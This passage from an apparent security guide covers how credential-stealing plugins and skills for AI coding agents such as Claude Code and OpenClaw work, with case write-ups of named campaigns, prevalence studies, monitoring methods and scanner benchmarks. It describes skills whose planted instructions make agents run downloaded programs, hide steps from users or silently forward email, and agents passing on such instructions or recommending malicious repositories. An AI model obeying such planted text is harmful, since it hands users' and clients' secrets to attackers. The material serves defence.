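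When a setting approves a command automatically, the logged event does not identify which setting, so a reviewer cannot tell a deliberate permission rule from a permissive mode. In sessions that a developer starts, Claude Code attributes every action to that developer. If a plugin causes the agent to upload a client's files, an investigator who does not know how actions are attributed could blame the developer.

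A repository's own settings cannot turn the export on or redirect it, but they can turn it off, unless the organisation has fixed the choice in its managed settings or the user has set it when starting Claude Code. The records should go to another machine, because a plugin that runs under the user's account can usually delete or edit logs in the user's home directory. Anthropic suggests testing the setup by submitting a prompt and checking that the matching event arrives.

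Most of the effort goes into analyzing the events. Anthropic states that Claude Code emits only raw events, and leaves comparison with normal activity and alerting to the customer's own system. By default, events can include the user's email address but not the text of prompts. With tool details on, the export also includes whole commands and file paths, and commands sometimes contain passwords. Anthropic advises turning that setting on only if the receiving system is approved to hold such material. A consultant should likewise check whether an outside monitoring service is approved to hold her clients' data before she uses it.

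The records available vary by product and plan. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the equivalent export for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, is limited to Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic says it logs all operations in sessions that run in its own cloud. Users of Codex, OpenClaw or Cursor need to check what each product records. Claude Code deletes local session transcripts after 30 days by default, so someone who discovers a theft two months later may have no transcript to read unless they have lengthened that period.

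### Recording at the operating-system level

The operating system handles every file a program opens and every connection it makes, so monitoring at that level can record what the runtime's log misses. Linux's audit system can log each attempt to open a chosen file, along with the program and account responsible. On Macs, the built-in command-line tool `eslogger` reports process and file events. On Windows, Microsoft's free Sysmon records process starts and network connections, and a separate auditing setting covers reads of selected files. Companies often have a commercial product that gathers similar data from every machine.

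A useful record includes each process's parent and full command line. Without them, a hook written in Python appears only as "Python", and the reviewer cannot tell which plugin started it. The parent record lets the reviewer trace the process back to Claude Code.

These records miss several things. Li and colleagues note that a program can read environment variables without leaving a trace in file records, because the variables are already in its memory. Most connections are encrypted, so network records show the address and perhaps the amount of data, but not the content. Mods run inside Claude Code's own process, so the operating system would attribute their activity to Claude Code.

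Recording everything produces an enormous number of entries and takes administrator rights and some skill to set up. It is also the most intrusive of these methods, since it covers every program the person uses and can reveal which websites they visit. It is much easier to watch only the places that hold credentials, such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`, and alert when an unexpected program opens one. The usual programs will open them too, so the first week is spent learning which entries are normal.

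One advantage of administrator rights is that an ordinary plugin cannot alter records that only an administrator can change, unless the user's account has standing administrator access.

### Alerting on changes to the agent's configuration

A plugin's changes to the agent's settings or standing instructions can remain after the plugin is removed, so they should have their own alert. Claude Code can run a user-defined hook when another program or an editor changes a settings file or a skill during a session. Anthropic's guide to hooks, as of July 2026, includes an example that logs each change, and the same kind of hook can block the change from taking effect.

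This hook works only while a session is open, and it does not cover CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. For those files, Li and colleagues recommend monitoring with checksums, which are values that change whenever a file's content does. They argue that this takes few resources and can be done now, since no legitimate skill needs to alter an agent's memory files without the user knowing. Keeping the files in version control such as git gives one person much the same protection, if they review the changes.

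A hook that watches for edits by matching Claude Code's editing tools does not run when the agent changes a file through a shell command. To cover all changes, Anthropic suggests adding a hook that scans the project folder each time the agent finishes responding.

Monitoring configuration checksums produces a few false alarms. For example, when a user answers a permission prompt with "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule to the user's settings, which also changes a checksum. The method intrudes little on privacy because its alerts concern only a handful of files. It cannot detect a theft that changes no configuration, such as when a hook reads a key and sends it away.

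### Planting decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks like a real key but gives access to nothing, and it raises an alarm when someone tries it. Canarytokens, a free service from the security company Thinkst, can generate a decoy AWS key and email its owner when anybody uses it. The owner puts the key where a thief would look, for example in the `~/.aws` folder, under a spare profile name so that their own tools don't use it by accident.

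No legitimate program should use a decoy credential, so an alert that one has been used needs little interpretation, and detection doesn't require knowing how the plugin works. A decoy can also be placed in an environment variable to catch theft that file records miss. Setting one up takes a few minutes. Decoys also intrude least on privacy, since they record nothing about the user's own work.

A decoy key triggers an alert only when someone uses it, not when a plugin copies it. A thief may wait weeks before using it, take only other kinds of secret, or recognise the decoy. An alert also shows only that something on the machine leaked the key, not which plugin did. It therefore helps to have the operating system monitor the decoy file too, since almost nothing has a reason to open it. Backup programs and virus scanners are the usual exceptions. An agent searching broadly for configuration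 files could also open it, but its owner would probably want to know about that anyway.

### The records report-maker would leave

Suppose an update to report-maker adds a step to its edit hook. The hook still marks the affected report as out of date, but it also reads the consultant's AWS credentials file and sends the contents to an outside server. A Mitiga press release on Business Wire in June 2026 described a similar hook that ran at the start of every agent session and sent local credentials to an attacker.

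The consultant asks the agent to fix a spreadsheet macro. The agent edits the file, and the hook runs in a fraction of a second.

| Record | What it requires | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation on screen | Nothing | The edit, with no mention of the hook's work |
| Debug log | Starting Claude Code in debug mode | The event, the hook's command, the plugin's name, a successful exit and the time taken |
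| Telemetry | The export | One hook matched, one succeeded, and the time taken |
| File record | A watch on the credentials file | A program started by Claude Code opened the file, with the time |
| Network record | Recording by the operating system | The same program connected to an outside address |
| Decoy alert | A decoy key in the same file | Nothing until somebody tries the key, then the time and source of the attempt |

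The first three records would look almost the same if the hook were doing only its stated job. Only the file record immediately shows the difference, because the consultant knows that this hook has no reason to open files in `~/.aws`. From that record alone, she would know only that something launched by Claude Code had opened her keys. By matching its time against the debug log, which names the plugin, she can tell that it was report-maker's hook.

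If the hook took the keys from environment variables, the file record would be empty, and only the network record or a decoy among the variables could reveal the theft. If it sent them to the publisher's own website, the address would look ordinary because the template server contacts that site every day, but a connection from the hook would be suspicious.

### Whether the records come too late

Monitoring an installed plugin mostly reveals a theft only after it has happened. The hook in the example finishes before anyone could read an alert, and a log can't undo the copying of a key.

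A copied key often does no harm until somebody uses it, though, so an alert that arrives within minutes may give its owner time to cancel it. Records also affect how much there is to clean up. If the consultant knows that the hook opened one file, she can replace the keys in that file first. Without that record, she knows only that report-maker was malicious, so she has to assume that it took everything her account could reach, including client credentials, and tell the clients so.

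Before exposing real credentials to report-maker, she could also run it for a few days under a separate account that holds only decoys, with file and network recording on, and compare the results with the three-line description. However, a trial covers only what the plugin does during it, and a hook that behaves well for a week can still behave differently after an update.

The objection is strongest for a person who works alone and will never read a log. Detailed telemetry is of little use to them, and they would do better to keep valuable keys off the machine. The measures still worth taking are an occasional inventory, a decoy key and monitoring of the credentials folder. The last two raise an alarm without anyone having to check.

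## What the documented credential thefts show

Most public accounts of credential theft through plugins come from security companies that found malicious plugins in a registry and analyzed them. These accounts describe the attackers' methods in detail but include little about the victims. The most complete one, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, covers a July 2026 campaign on skills.sh and provides enough dates and files to trace the theft from installation onwards.

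### One theft from installation to later use

The campaign imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool whose makers supply skills for it. On 2 July an operator using an invented GitHub name created a look-alike web domain and GitHub organisation, then copied all of Paperclip's public code, including its skills, into the organisation. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh and people were installing them.

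| Step | What happened | Default that let it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | People installed Paperclip's skills from the look-alike publisher; the skill files were clean until 11 July | The registry accepted an unknown publisher and kept the same entry when the contents changed |
| Activation | A setup document told the agent to download a program and run it | The runtime gives the model a skill's text as instructions, and the agent can run shell commands |
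| Reading | The program looked for secrets in more than 100 places | Any program under the user's account can open the user's files |
| Sending out | The program sent what it found to the operator's server | Nothing limits which addresses a program may contact |
| Later use | Zenity Labs reports none | Many keys work from any machine until their owner cancels them |

On 11 July the operator added the malicious setup document in seven places. That day the skill family reached eighth place on the registry's trending list, with about 46,600 installs displayed across six skills. A user who had read the skill files on 8 July would have found the genuine text.

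Reading only the main files on 12 July would not have helped much either, because they still described ordinary work. The harmful command was in the separate setup document, which the agent was supposed to open only when someone wanted to install or start Paperclip. The attack exploited this third stage of progressive disclosure. The skills also referred to one another, so a planning skill with no command in it could lead the agent to the document. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user would normally have seen a prompt before the command ran, but in the middle of an installation, when a download looks normal.

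The program that arrived was about 10 kilobytes. On a Mac or Linux machine, it checked 127 locations, including those for SSH keys, cloud and GitHub logins, `.env` files and AI coding tool settings. It did not need a password or an operating system flaw. It combined the contents of the files it found into one message and sent it to an address that looked like a feedback form. The agent's instructions were to delete the program afterward.

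The operator had prepared three other triggers: a Python package that ran the theft when used, an installation script added on 30 July, and altered code in the copied Paperclip server. A user who refused the command in the setup document could still have set off one of these by installing the copied software.

Zenity Labs recommends that investigators search records of outgoing connections for the operator's domain, match any hits to files on the machine, and check whether an agent used skills from `getpaperclipai/paperclip` or `browser-use-headless/browser-use-headless-skill`. If the program ran, they should treat the whole machine as compromised. Without network records, it may be impossible to tell whether the program ran, because it deleted itself. The safe course is then to replace every key it could have reached.

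The same operator published credential-stealing packages on PyPI on 13 and 20 July. Outside researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. The poisoned skills stayed up for three weeks, until Zenity reported them. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within twelve hours of the report. One operator's case is weak evidence for comparing registries, and PyPI has had many more years to attract people who check new uploads. Still, a harmful line in an installation guide is probably harder to notice than harmful code in a package, because installation guides are full of download commands.

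### ClawHavoc

In ClawHavoc, the largest campaign on OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, the attackers mostly relied on users to install the malware themselves. Koi (2026), the security company that named the campaign, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around 1 February and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which it attributed to ClawHavoc.

These skills had professional-looking documentation with a "prerequisites" section that told readers to download a helper program or paste a command into a terminal. The helper was an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and keys and sends them to its operator. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. According to Koi, it takes keychain passwords, browser data, SSH keys, shell history, files from common folders and more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

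The runtime's permission prompts do not apply to a command that a person pastes into their own terminal, but the agent can still help the thief. Trend Micro, another security company, describes agents acting as trusted intermediaries by passing on the fake setup requirement, after which a dialogue box asked the user for their password. That variant of Atomic Stealer took Apple and KeePass password stores but ignored `.env` files. The program in the Paperclip campaign targeted `.env` files but not password stores. Moving secrets from one of these places to the other would have protected a user from one campaign and exposed them to the other.

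A few ClawHub skills needed no help from the user. One posed as a weather tool, read the settings file where OpenClaw users keep keys for paid AI services, and sent the contents to a web address, much like the altered report-maker hook imagined earlier. Two others searched a betting market as promised, but contained a hidden line that opened the machine to the attacker during an ordinary search.

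Published counts of ClawHavoc's malicious skills differ, mostly because researchers counted at different times and in different ways. OpenSourceMalware, a research group that found the campaign independently, counted 28 skills from 27 to 29 January and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February. *ClawHavoc*, a report from the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, gives at least 1,184 malicious packages as of 5 February, counted across ClawHub's full history and including packages already removed. Koi kept scanning the registry as it grew and had counted 824 by 16 February.

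In all the counts, the malicious packages came from a handful of publishers. Antiy traced its 1,184 packages to twelve accounts, two of which uploaded 1,067 (90%). VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service owned by Google, examined 314 skills from the busiest account and judged every one malicious. Mass publishing was easy because ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old upload skills. In response, OpenClaw's founder added a reporting feature that hides a skill once three people have reported it.

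ClawHub also began screening uploads, which reduced the problem, but Unit 42, the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, examined the registry between February and May and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. One, published on 17 May, reused the fake prerequisite to deliver a new infostealer. A server from the original campaign was still delivering malware more than three months after the first disclosure. Two of the five skills used the agent to make money for their authors instead of stealing credentials. One of these steered users to financial products through paid referral links.

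### The fake Claude Code plugins of November 2026

In late November 2026, the security company AIR Security reported a campaign against Claude Code users and named it TrojanPony. According to Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe*, a GitHub account published "improved" versions of popular skills and plugins at the end of July. These copies kept the originals' functions and added a hidden Windows program. One copy ran the program during installation, and the plugin version did so with administrator rights in a hidden window. Another ran it each time the agent called the tool.

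The program was a genuine, signed updater from the text editor Notepad++, which loaded a tampered library from the same folder. The library set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore certain folders and then installed MopsStealer, which downloaded more modules, including one that steals credentials. Clubic gives two signs to look for: an `.exe` file next to `gup.xml` and `libcurl.dll` in Claude Code's skill or plugin folders, and a `RuntimeBroker.exe` outside Windows' System32 folder. A plugin with administrator rights could alter the operating system's activity records, so those records are weaker evidence in this case.

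AIR Security counted 487 public repositories containing the malware on 26 November. Tamindir's *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir* breaks the number down into 413 copies of the fake skills, 51 repositories for a fake version of the game GTA VI, 20 belonging to real developers and three fake AI applications. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) points out that the count does not show how many computers were infected. GitHub no longer hosts the original account, but copies made by other accounts remained after its removal. One fake was still on skills.sh in late November with passing results from three security scanners.

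The 20 real repositories are the clearest example of what happens to a stolen credential. The attackers used one developer's GitHub token to add their files to projects he controlled. The token may have come from an earlier theft rather than a fake plugin. Either way, people who trusted those projects became targets because someone else's token was stolen. The consultant in the report-maker example would run the same risk with a client's cloud account.

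Most of these campaigns involve skills, but attackers have also disguised malware as MCP servers. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) covers FakeGit, a campaign with about 7,600 malicious repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. FakeGit's infostealer takes live login sessions as well as passwords, so changing a password does not lock the thief out.

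FakeGit also reached agents through their own searches. Researchers at the security company Island asked agents to find a free skill or server without giving them a link, and Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all found repositories from the campaign. Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended the same malicious server as their first choice for shopping at Walmart. In one run, Claude Code recommended a genuine skill but also passed on the malicious one's instructions, including the advice to click past a Windows security warning. In other runs, it looked more closely and refused to recommend the malicious skill. A person who asks an agent to choose a plugin may therefore never see the page that would have made them suspicious.

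### A study of 98,380 skills

Case reports cannot show how common malicious skills are. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, tried to measure this by collecting every skill they could from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp, in January 2026. They narrowed the collection in four steps:

1. They searched 98,380 skills for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading stored passwords or hiding instructions in comments, with a language model helping to read the prose. This flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.
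2. They ran each flagged skill several times in an isolated container that held fake API and SSH keys, and recorded its file, system and network activity for up to 60 seconds.
3. In 762 cases they saw at least one warning sign, such as a connection to an address that the documentation did not mention or a fake key leaving the container.
4. Two researchers reviewed all 762 separately and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with alarming functions, such as password managers and programs for testing security.

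The 157 make up 0.16% of the collection. A single actor produced 85 of them (54.1%) by filling in one template with a different brand name each time. Each contained the same 26 lines of text, including an assurance that credentials never left the user's machine.

Liu and colleagues describe two main kinds of attack. In 110 skills, the attack downloaded and ran outside code, and often collected credentials too. Another 16 contained text meant to override the agent's rules or keep it from telling the user something. One email skill, for example, had the agent copy every message to an outside address without telling the user. Eight skills did both. Of the individual problems the researchers labelled, 84% were in SKILL.md files and 8.5% in scripts.

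Of the 157 malicious skills, 115 (73%) had hidden features, meaning behaviour that nobody could infer from the documentation. Nearly half of those features were undocumented network addresses, so comparing a plugin's connections with its description would catch many malicious skills, though about a quarter had nothing hidden to find. The researchers also report that hidden features rose from 0% of basic skills to 86% of intermediate and 100% of advanced ones, but the 0% and 100% follow from their definitions, which exclude hidden features from basic skills and require them in advanced ones.

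The 157 are a minimum. The researchers re-examined a tenth of the flagged skills that they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, they missed about 78 attacks in total, which would raise the overall rate to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds. A dormant trigger does not prove malice, but if all of these skills were malicious, the overall rate would be just over 4%. The true figure for those registries in that month is somewhere in that range, probably much nearer the bottom, because many of the suspicious skills turned out to be legitimate tools.

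### Skills that leak credentials by accident

A skill can also expose credentials because its author was careless. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on skillsmp as of 12 February 2026. They looked for code and text that handled secrets, then tested 3,156 candidates with fake credentials in containers running Claude Code. Each ran three times on a normal task and three times with hostile text planted in the material it had to process.

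The sample contained 520 skills confirmed to leak credentials, or 3.1% of the total. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 were careless. Among the careless skills, 237 leaked only when the hostile text was present, and the other 200 leaked during normal use.

Chen and colleagues found that debug messages exposed credentials in 352 of the 437 skills that leaked them through carelessness. A developer often adds a line that prints a login token to a script's output, to check that the login worked, and then forgets to remove it. In an ordinary program the token appears on the user's own screen, but when an agent runs the script, the token goes into the model's context window with the rest of the output. An attacker could then extract it by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads later.

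Report-maker could do the same even if its author were honest. If its PDF script printed all its environment variables whenever a conversion failed, one badly formatted note would put the consultant's API keys into the conversation. A scanner that looks for malicious intent would have no reason to flag the script.

Of the 437 careless skills, 107 had a secret written directly into their files, and some of these also printed secrets. The secret usually belongs to the skill's author, who therefore bears most of the risk. The person who installs the skill is mainly at risk if the key opens a service that will hold their data. Chen and colleagues also report that 72% of these cases came from projects whose change histories mention AI coding tools. Without the same percentage for projects that keep secrets out of their code, this doesn't show that the tools are to blame.

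The less common leaks came from passing secrets on the command line, where other programs can see them, and from leaving them in temporary files. One skill wrote a developer's private signing key to a folder that any program on the machine could read. The researchers call 89.6% of the affected skills immediately exploitable. With the careless ones, someone still has to get access to the conversation, the process list or the file to steal a secret, so not every run leads to a theft.

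### Why published rates run from 0.16% to 26%

The highest commonly cited figure, 26.1%, comes from an earlier scan of 31,132 skills by a team that shares researchers with both of these studies. The table lists it with the other published rates. All months are in 2026, and where a source gives counts, the shares are calculated from them.

| Source | Count | Share | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
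| Earlier scan | About 8,100 of 31,132 | 26.1% | Skills with at least one risky pattern |
| Snyk, February | 534 of 3,984 | 13.4% | Skills with a critical security issue on ClawHub and skills.sh |
| Koi, 1 February | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% | Malicious skills on ClawHub |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 of about 10,700 | 7.7% | Malicious skills on ClawHub |
| Pandey and colleagues, July and August | 338 of 6,309 | 5.4% | Skills that a model rated malicious or suspicious on ClawHub and skillsmp |
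| Liu and colleagues, January | 4,287 of 98,380 | 4.4% | Skills flagged before any test |
| Chen and colleagues, February | 520 of 17,022 | 3.1% | Skills that leak credentials, by accident or design |
| Snyk, February | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% | Confirmed malicious payloads |
| Chen and colleagues, February | 83 of 17,022 | 0.49% | Confirmed malicious skills on skillsmp |
| Liu and colleagues, January | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% | Confirmed malicious skills on skills.rest and skillsmp |

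The rates in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 160. Most of that difference comes from confirmation, since Liu and colleagues flagged 27 skills for every one they confirmed, which lowers the rate from 4.4% to 0.16%. The remaining factor of six, from 26.1% to 4.4%, comes from using a different list of patterns on a different collection. The earlier scan counted weaknesses of any origin, including honest mistakes.

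The same gap appears within a single study. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, from Snyk, a company that sells security scanning to developers, reports 534 skills with critical issues and 76 confirmed payloads, a ratio of seven to one. In its headline for the study, Snyk (2026) announced 1,467 malicious payloads, nineteen times the number it had confirmed. Anyone quoting a rate should check which of these counts it uses.

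Koi found that 11.9% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious, about 75 times the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues found in a larger study. The rates differ because the studies covered different registries. ClawHub was small at the time, and one campaign, ClawHavoc, had just flooded it. Koi's rate would be 0.24% (6 of 2,522) without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, and the larger study's rate would be 0.07% without the 85 skills from a single actor. A registry's rate seems to depend mainly on whether somebody is running a campaign there.

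The malicious rate can also change within weeks. On ClawHub, the number of malicious skills more than doubled between 1 and 16 February, but the rate fell by a third because the registry had nearly quadrupled. On skillsmp, the confirmed rate rose from 0.19% in the January study to 0.49% in the February one. ClawHavoc is probably part of the reason. The February sample includes skills that download from a ClawHavoc server, and skillsmp lists public GitHub projects, where people had copied ClawHub's skills. The two studies also used different tests, so some of the rise may not be real.

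These rates don't measure a particular user's chance of installing something malicious. Snyk told readers that a skill installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, which would be correct only if people picked skills at random. People tend to choose popular skills, but popularity doesn't reliably protect them. The Paperclip copies were on a trending list, and five of the TrojanPony repositories had a combined 2,482 GitHub stars, which AIR Security thinks the attackers bought.

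### What nobody has counted

The sources contain no reliable figure for how many people lost credentials or for the losses that followed. The numbers that look like victim counts measure earlier stages of the process.

Zenity's figure of 1.7 million is the sum of the install counters for the Paperclip family, and Zenity Labs states that it does not know how many separate users this represents. Several skills displayed nearly 300,000 installs each, so someone who installed the whole family would have been counted about six times. One skill displayed 2,264 installs on the first day skills.sh recorded it, three days after the operator copied the code. Those installs may have come from people who mistook the operator for the original publisher, or the operator may have inflated the counter, as Mitiga's researchers reportedly did for their own test skill on the same registry. Some of the 1.7 million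 installs also date from before 11 July, when the skill files were harmless.

Even a real installation of the poisoned version did not always lead to a theft. The main trigger worked only if the user wanted Paperclip itself set up, the agent followed the document, and the runtime or a person allowed the command. The machine also had to hold something worth stealing. The same caution applies to FakeGit's 14 million downloads, which Help Net Security reports for files in about 200 repositories, and to the 14,285 downloads that Antiy found for 60 ClawHavoc skills still online. A download may come from a scanner, a mirror or a researcher.

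Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) states that ClawHavoc led to 247,000 confirmed installations and the theft of $2.3 million in cryptocurrency. Tencent gives no source for either number, and neither appears in Koi's original report. Tencent also describes the twelve publisher accounts as compromised, while Antiy says the attackers registered as developers themselves. The loss figure could be true, since wallets were a main target, but it isn't reliable enough to repeat as fact.

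Better numbers would have to come from the attackers' servers or from the victims, and many victims could not supply them. A stolen key looks the same to its owner as an untouched one, and someone who gets a strange cloud bill in October may never connect it with a skill installed in July. The counts also leave out plugins that nobody has caught or that companies share privately, because researchers have mostly searched public registries. The absence of confirmed losses is therefore weak evidence that losses were small.

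## Checking a plugin before installing it and fixing its version

Every campaign described above needed a person or an agent to install something, so checking a plugin first can prevent a theft that monitoring would only record. The check has six steps: identify the publisher, read the instructions and scripts, list what the plugin fetches from elsewhere, scan it, try it in a disposable environment, and install a fixed version. None of the plugin's code runs until the fifth step, and a reviewer who finds a problem at any step can skip the rest.

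It is safer to inspect a plugin by downloading its files as an ordinary archive and opening them in a text editor, because the plugin's own installation command may run code, and an agent started inside the folder may load the plugin's settings.

### Identify the publisher

To find out who can change a plugin's code, a user can start at the website of the company or person who supposedly wrote it and follow the link from there to the repository. A glance at the names would not have exposed the Paperclip thieves' look-alike domain and organisation. The user can then check the account's age and earlier work. The fake Paperclip organisation was three days old when people began installing from it.

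Stars and download counts are little help in judging a publisher. In June 2026 the security company AIR, which later reported TrojanPony, tested this with `brand-landingpage`, a skill that offered to build web pages with Google's Stitch design tool. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository that had about 36,000 stars and 156 skills. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and it then appeared under the repository's star count.

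A publisher with a long, genuine history may also have lost control of the repository. *Plugin4Shell*, AIR's September 2026 disclosure, mentions 925 skills in active use whose repositories had been taken over from the original maintainers, affecting 134,000 agents by AIR's count. A new owner, or a burst of changes from an unfamiliar contributor after a long silence, is a reason to ask the maintainer what happened. From this step, the user learns whom they are trusting and whom to contact if something goes wrong, but not whether the code is safe.

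### Read the instructions and scripts

Read every file in the package, including those that look like background material, because the harmful command in the Paperclip campaign was in a separate setup document. Read the raw text, since a formatted web page hides comments. A useful order is the skill's header, any commands embedded in its text, the hook and server settings, and then the scripts. At each part, compare what it does with the least it would need for its job. These are the main things to look for:

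- a file path outside the project, especially one in the folders that hold credentials;
- code that reads or prints all the environment variables;
- a network connection from a part that has no need for one;
- a download of further code, or an instruction to run something from elsewhere;
- an instruction to keep a step from the user or to avoid troubling them with it;
- a block of encoded text that nobody could read.

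An honest plugin may contain several of these, so the reviewer has to judge whether each action fits the plugin's advertised job. A person who knows the job can often judge this better than a program.

AIR's test skill shows that even a careful reader may find little sign that a skill is malicious. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the file, which was still in the marketplace repository in late September. It contained no harmful line. Its instructions told the agent to consult the documentation for Stitch's software development kit, treat that documentation as authoritative, install the kit if it was missing, and avoid troubling the user with technical details. Hoppe notes that a well-meaning author would write much the same instructions for a new and changing product. The only fault was the documentation's address, which belonged to AIR, not Google, and appeared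 at the opposite end of the file from the instruction that relied on it. A reader who didn't know Google's real address had almost no chance of noticing.

Reading a small plugin's own files can answer most questions about them. Report-maker has three short programs and a page of instructions, which someone who can follow Python could check in perhaps an hour. A user who can't read code should ask someone who can, or choose a simpler plugin. A language model can also help, but it should be used in a chat session without tools or files it can act on, because text written to steer an agent may also steer a model reviewing it.

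### List what the plugin fetches from elsewhere

A plugin's own files are often the smaller part of what runs. The rest may be dependencies, which are packages by other authors that its code needs, or web pages that the agent reads for further instructions. *skills registry threat models* (2026) notes that one skill can use several package managers (the tools that download dependencies) at once, so a user may have to look in several places to find every dependency.

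References to outside packages and URLs are too common to be a warning sign on their own. PromptArmor's *50 percent of skills include external packages and urls* reports them in 52.1% of 1,046,413 skills. AIR counted only add-ons that rely on untrusted outside sources for their instructions and found 17,822 among 142,836, or about one in eight, with 6.7 million installations in total. Both companies sell products that check plugins, and AIR used its own definition of an untrusted source.

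For each item, the user needs to know who can change it and what a change would do. The list for report-maker might look like this:

| Outside item | Who can change it | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| PDF library, with no version given | The library's maintainers | New code runs the next time the script downloads the library |
| Setup guide on a web page that SKILL.md links to | Whoever controls the page | The agent reads new instructions |
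| Report templates from the publisher's website | The publisher | New text reaches the agent, and some of it could act as instructions |
| Packages that the template server needs | Dozens of maintainers | New code runs when the server's environment is rebuilt |

Each row shows how the review can become outdated even if the files the consultant read don't change. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* works through the case in the first row. A Python script can list the packages it needs in comments at its top, and a common tool reads that list, downloads the packages and runs the script. If the list gives no versions, the tool downloads the newest releases, so a package's author can publish a harmful release months after a reviewer has approved the script. SafeDep stresses that the Python tools are not at fault, since they support exact versions but don't require them. Nearly empty packages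 deserve particular suspicion. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found hundreds of reserved, empty package names that it believes attackers were keeping for later.

AIR's test is an example of the second row. The link in its skill first led to the genuine Stitch documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with one that told agents to download and run a script, which collected only the user's email address. AIR says the script reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The Next Web treats that figure with caution, because it comes from AIR alone and AIR was launching a managed marketplace at the time. Whatever the true figure, the method works because the scanners check the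 package and the harmful instructions are on a page outside it.

A user can often remove the problem by hand. The consultant could copy the setup guide into the skill's folder and point the link to the copy, specify an exact version of the PDF library, and store the templates on her own machine. If the plugin can't work without a live page, whoever controls that page is in effect one of its authors, so the publisher check applies to them too.

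Hoppe prefers that people write their own skills. This is realistic for a skill that is mostly prose. The consultant knows her report format better than any publisher, and a page of instructions plus a well-known PDF library might replace the whole bundle. It is less realistic for an MCP server that connects to a complicated service.

### Scan the files

A rule-based scanner searches files for fixed patterns, such as a known malicious program or a command that sends data out. A model-based scanner has a language model read the instructions and scripts together and judge their purpose. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from ClawHub and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. A language model wrote the other 3,214 to cover 108 combinations of attack type,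 behaviour and hiding place. The researchers kept only the generated skills that showed evidence of the attack in a monitored test run. The harmless skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub.

The researchers tested nine products in twelve configurations. The table lists seven of them, and its last column is calculated from the number of harmless skills each one flagged.

| Scanner | Approach | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
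|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Rules | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules and model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Rules and model | 98.4% | 23.4% |

Cisco's and Sentry's products each appear both with and without a model, which makes them the best evidence of what a model contributes. With a model, each caught far more malicious skills but also flagged far more harmless ones. Guo and colleagues say both changes occur because downloading a helper program or asking for a token can be an attack or an ordinary setup step, and the only way to tell is to compare the action with the skill's stated purpose. Using a model doesn't alone determine how well a scanner performs.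 One rule-based scanner caught 84% of the malicious skills, but by flagging nearly two thirds of the harmless ones too, and one model-based scanner caught less than half of the malicious ones.

Attacks written in prose are harder to catch than attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the skills with malicious code and 74.8% of those whose attack lay in the instructions. Cisco's rules alone caught 46.9% and 18.7%. Pairing a general software scanner with a detector for hostile prompts didn't solve this, because the tested pairs that caught nearly everything also flagged most of the harmless skills.

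These figures depend heavily on the test set, four fifths of which a model wrote. On the 703 real skills alone, VirusTotal caught 87.9%, four times its overall rate. The real skills were much alike, with 81% from two accounts and 86.6% delivering malware through a fake prerequisite, which is the sort of thing antivirus engines recognise. Credential theft matters most here, and of the 33 real skills that stole credentials directly, VirusTotal caught only three, while Sentry's scanner with a model caught 27. The sample is small, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. The model-based scanners in the table above ran on small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer and larger models may do better.

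Scanners also raise false alarms about plugins in everyday use. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, Churchill (2026) ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector, using only its rules, on the 53 skills his small company uses. The scanner advised against installing 15, almost all of them official plugins from the makers of the company's tools. In a registry-wide analysis, Unit 42 attributed 81.1% of the classified findings to developer oversights, such as documentation errors and unused declarations, and 18.9% to hostile intent.

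The score therefore matters less than the line the scanner flagged. If the line makes sense for the plugin's job, the alarm was probably false, but a line nobody can explain is enough reason to reject the plugin. A second scanner is of limited help in deciding, because seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of the flags they raised between them, according to research cited by The Next Web.

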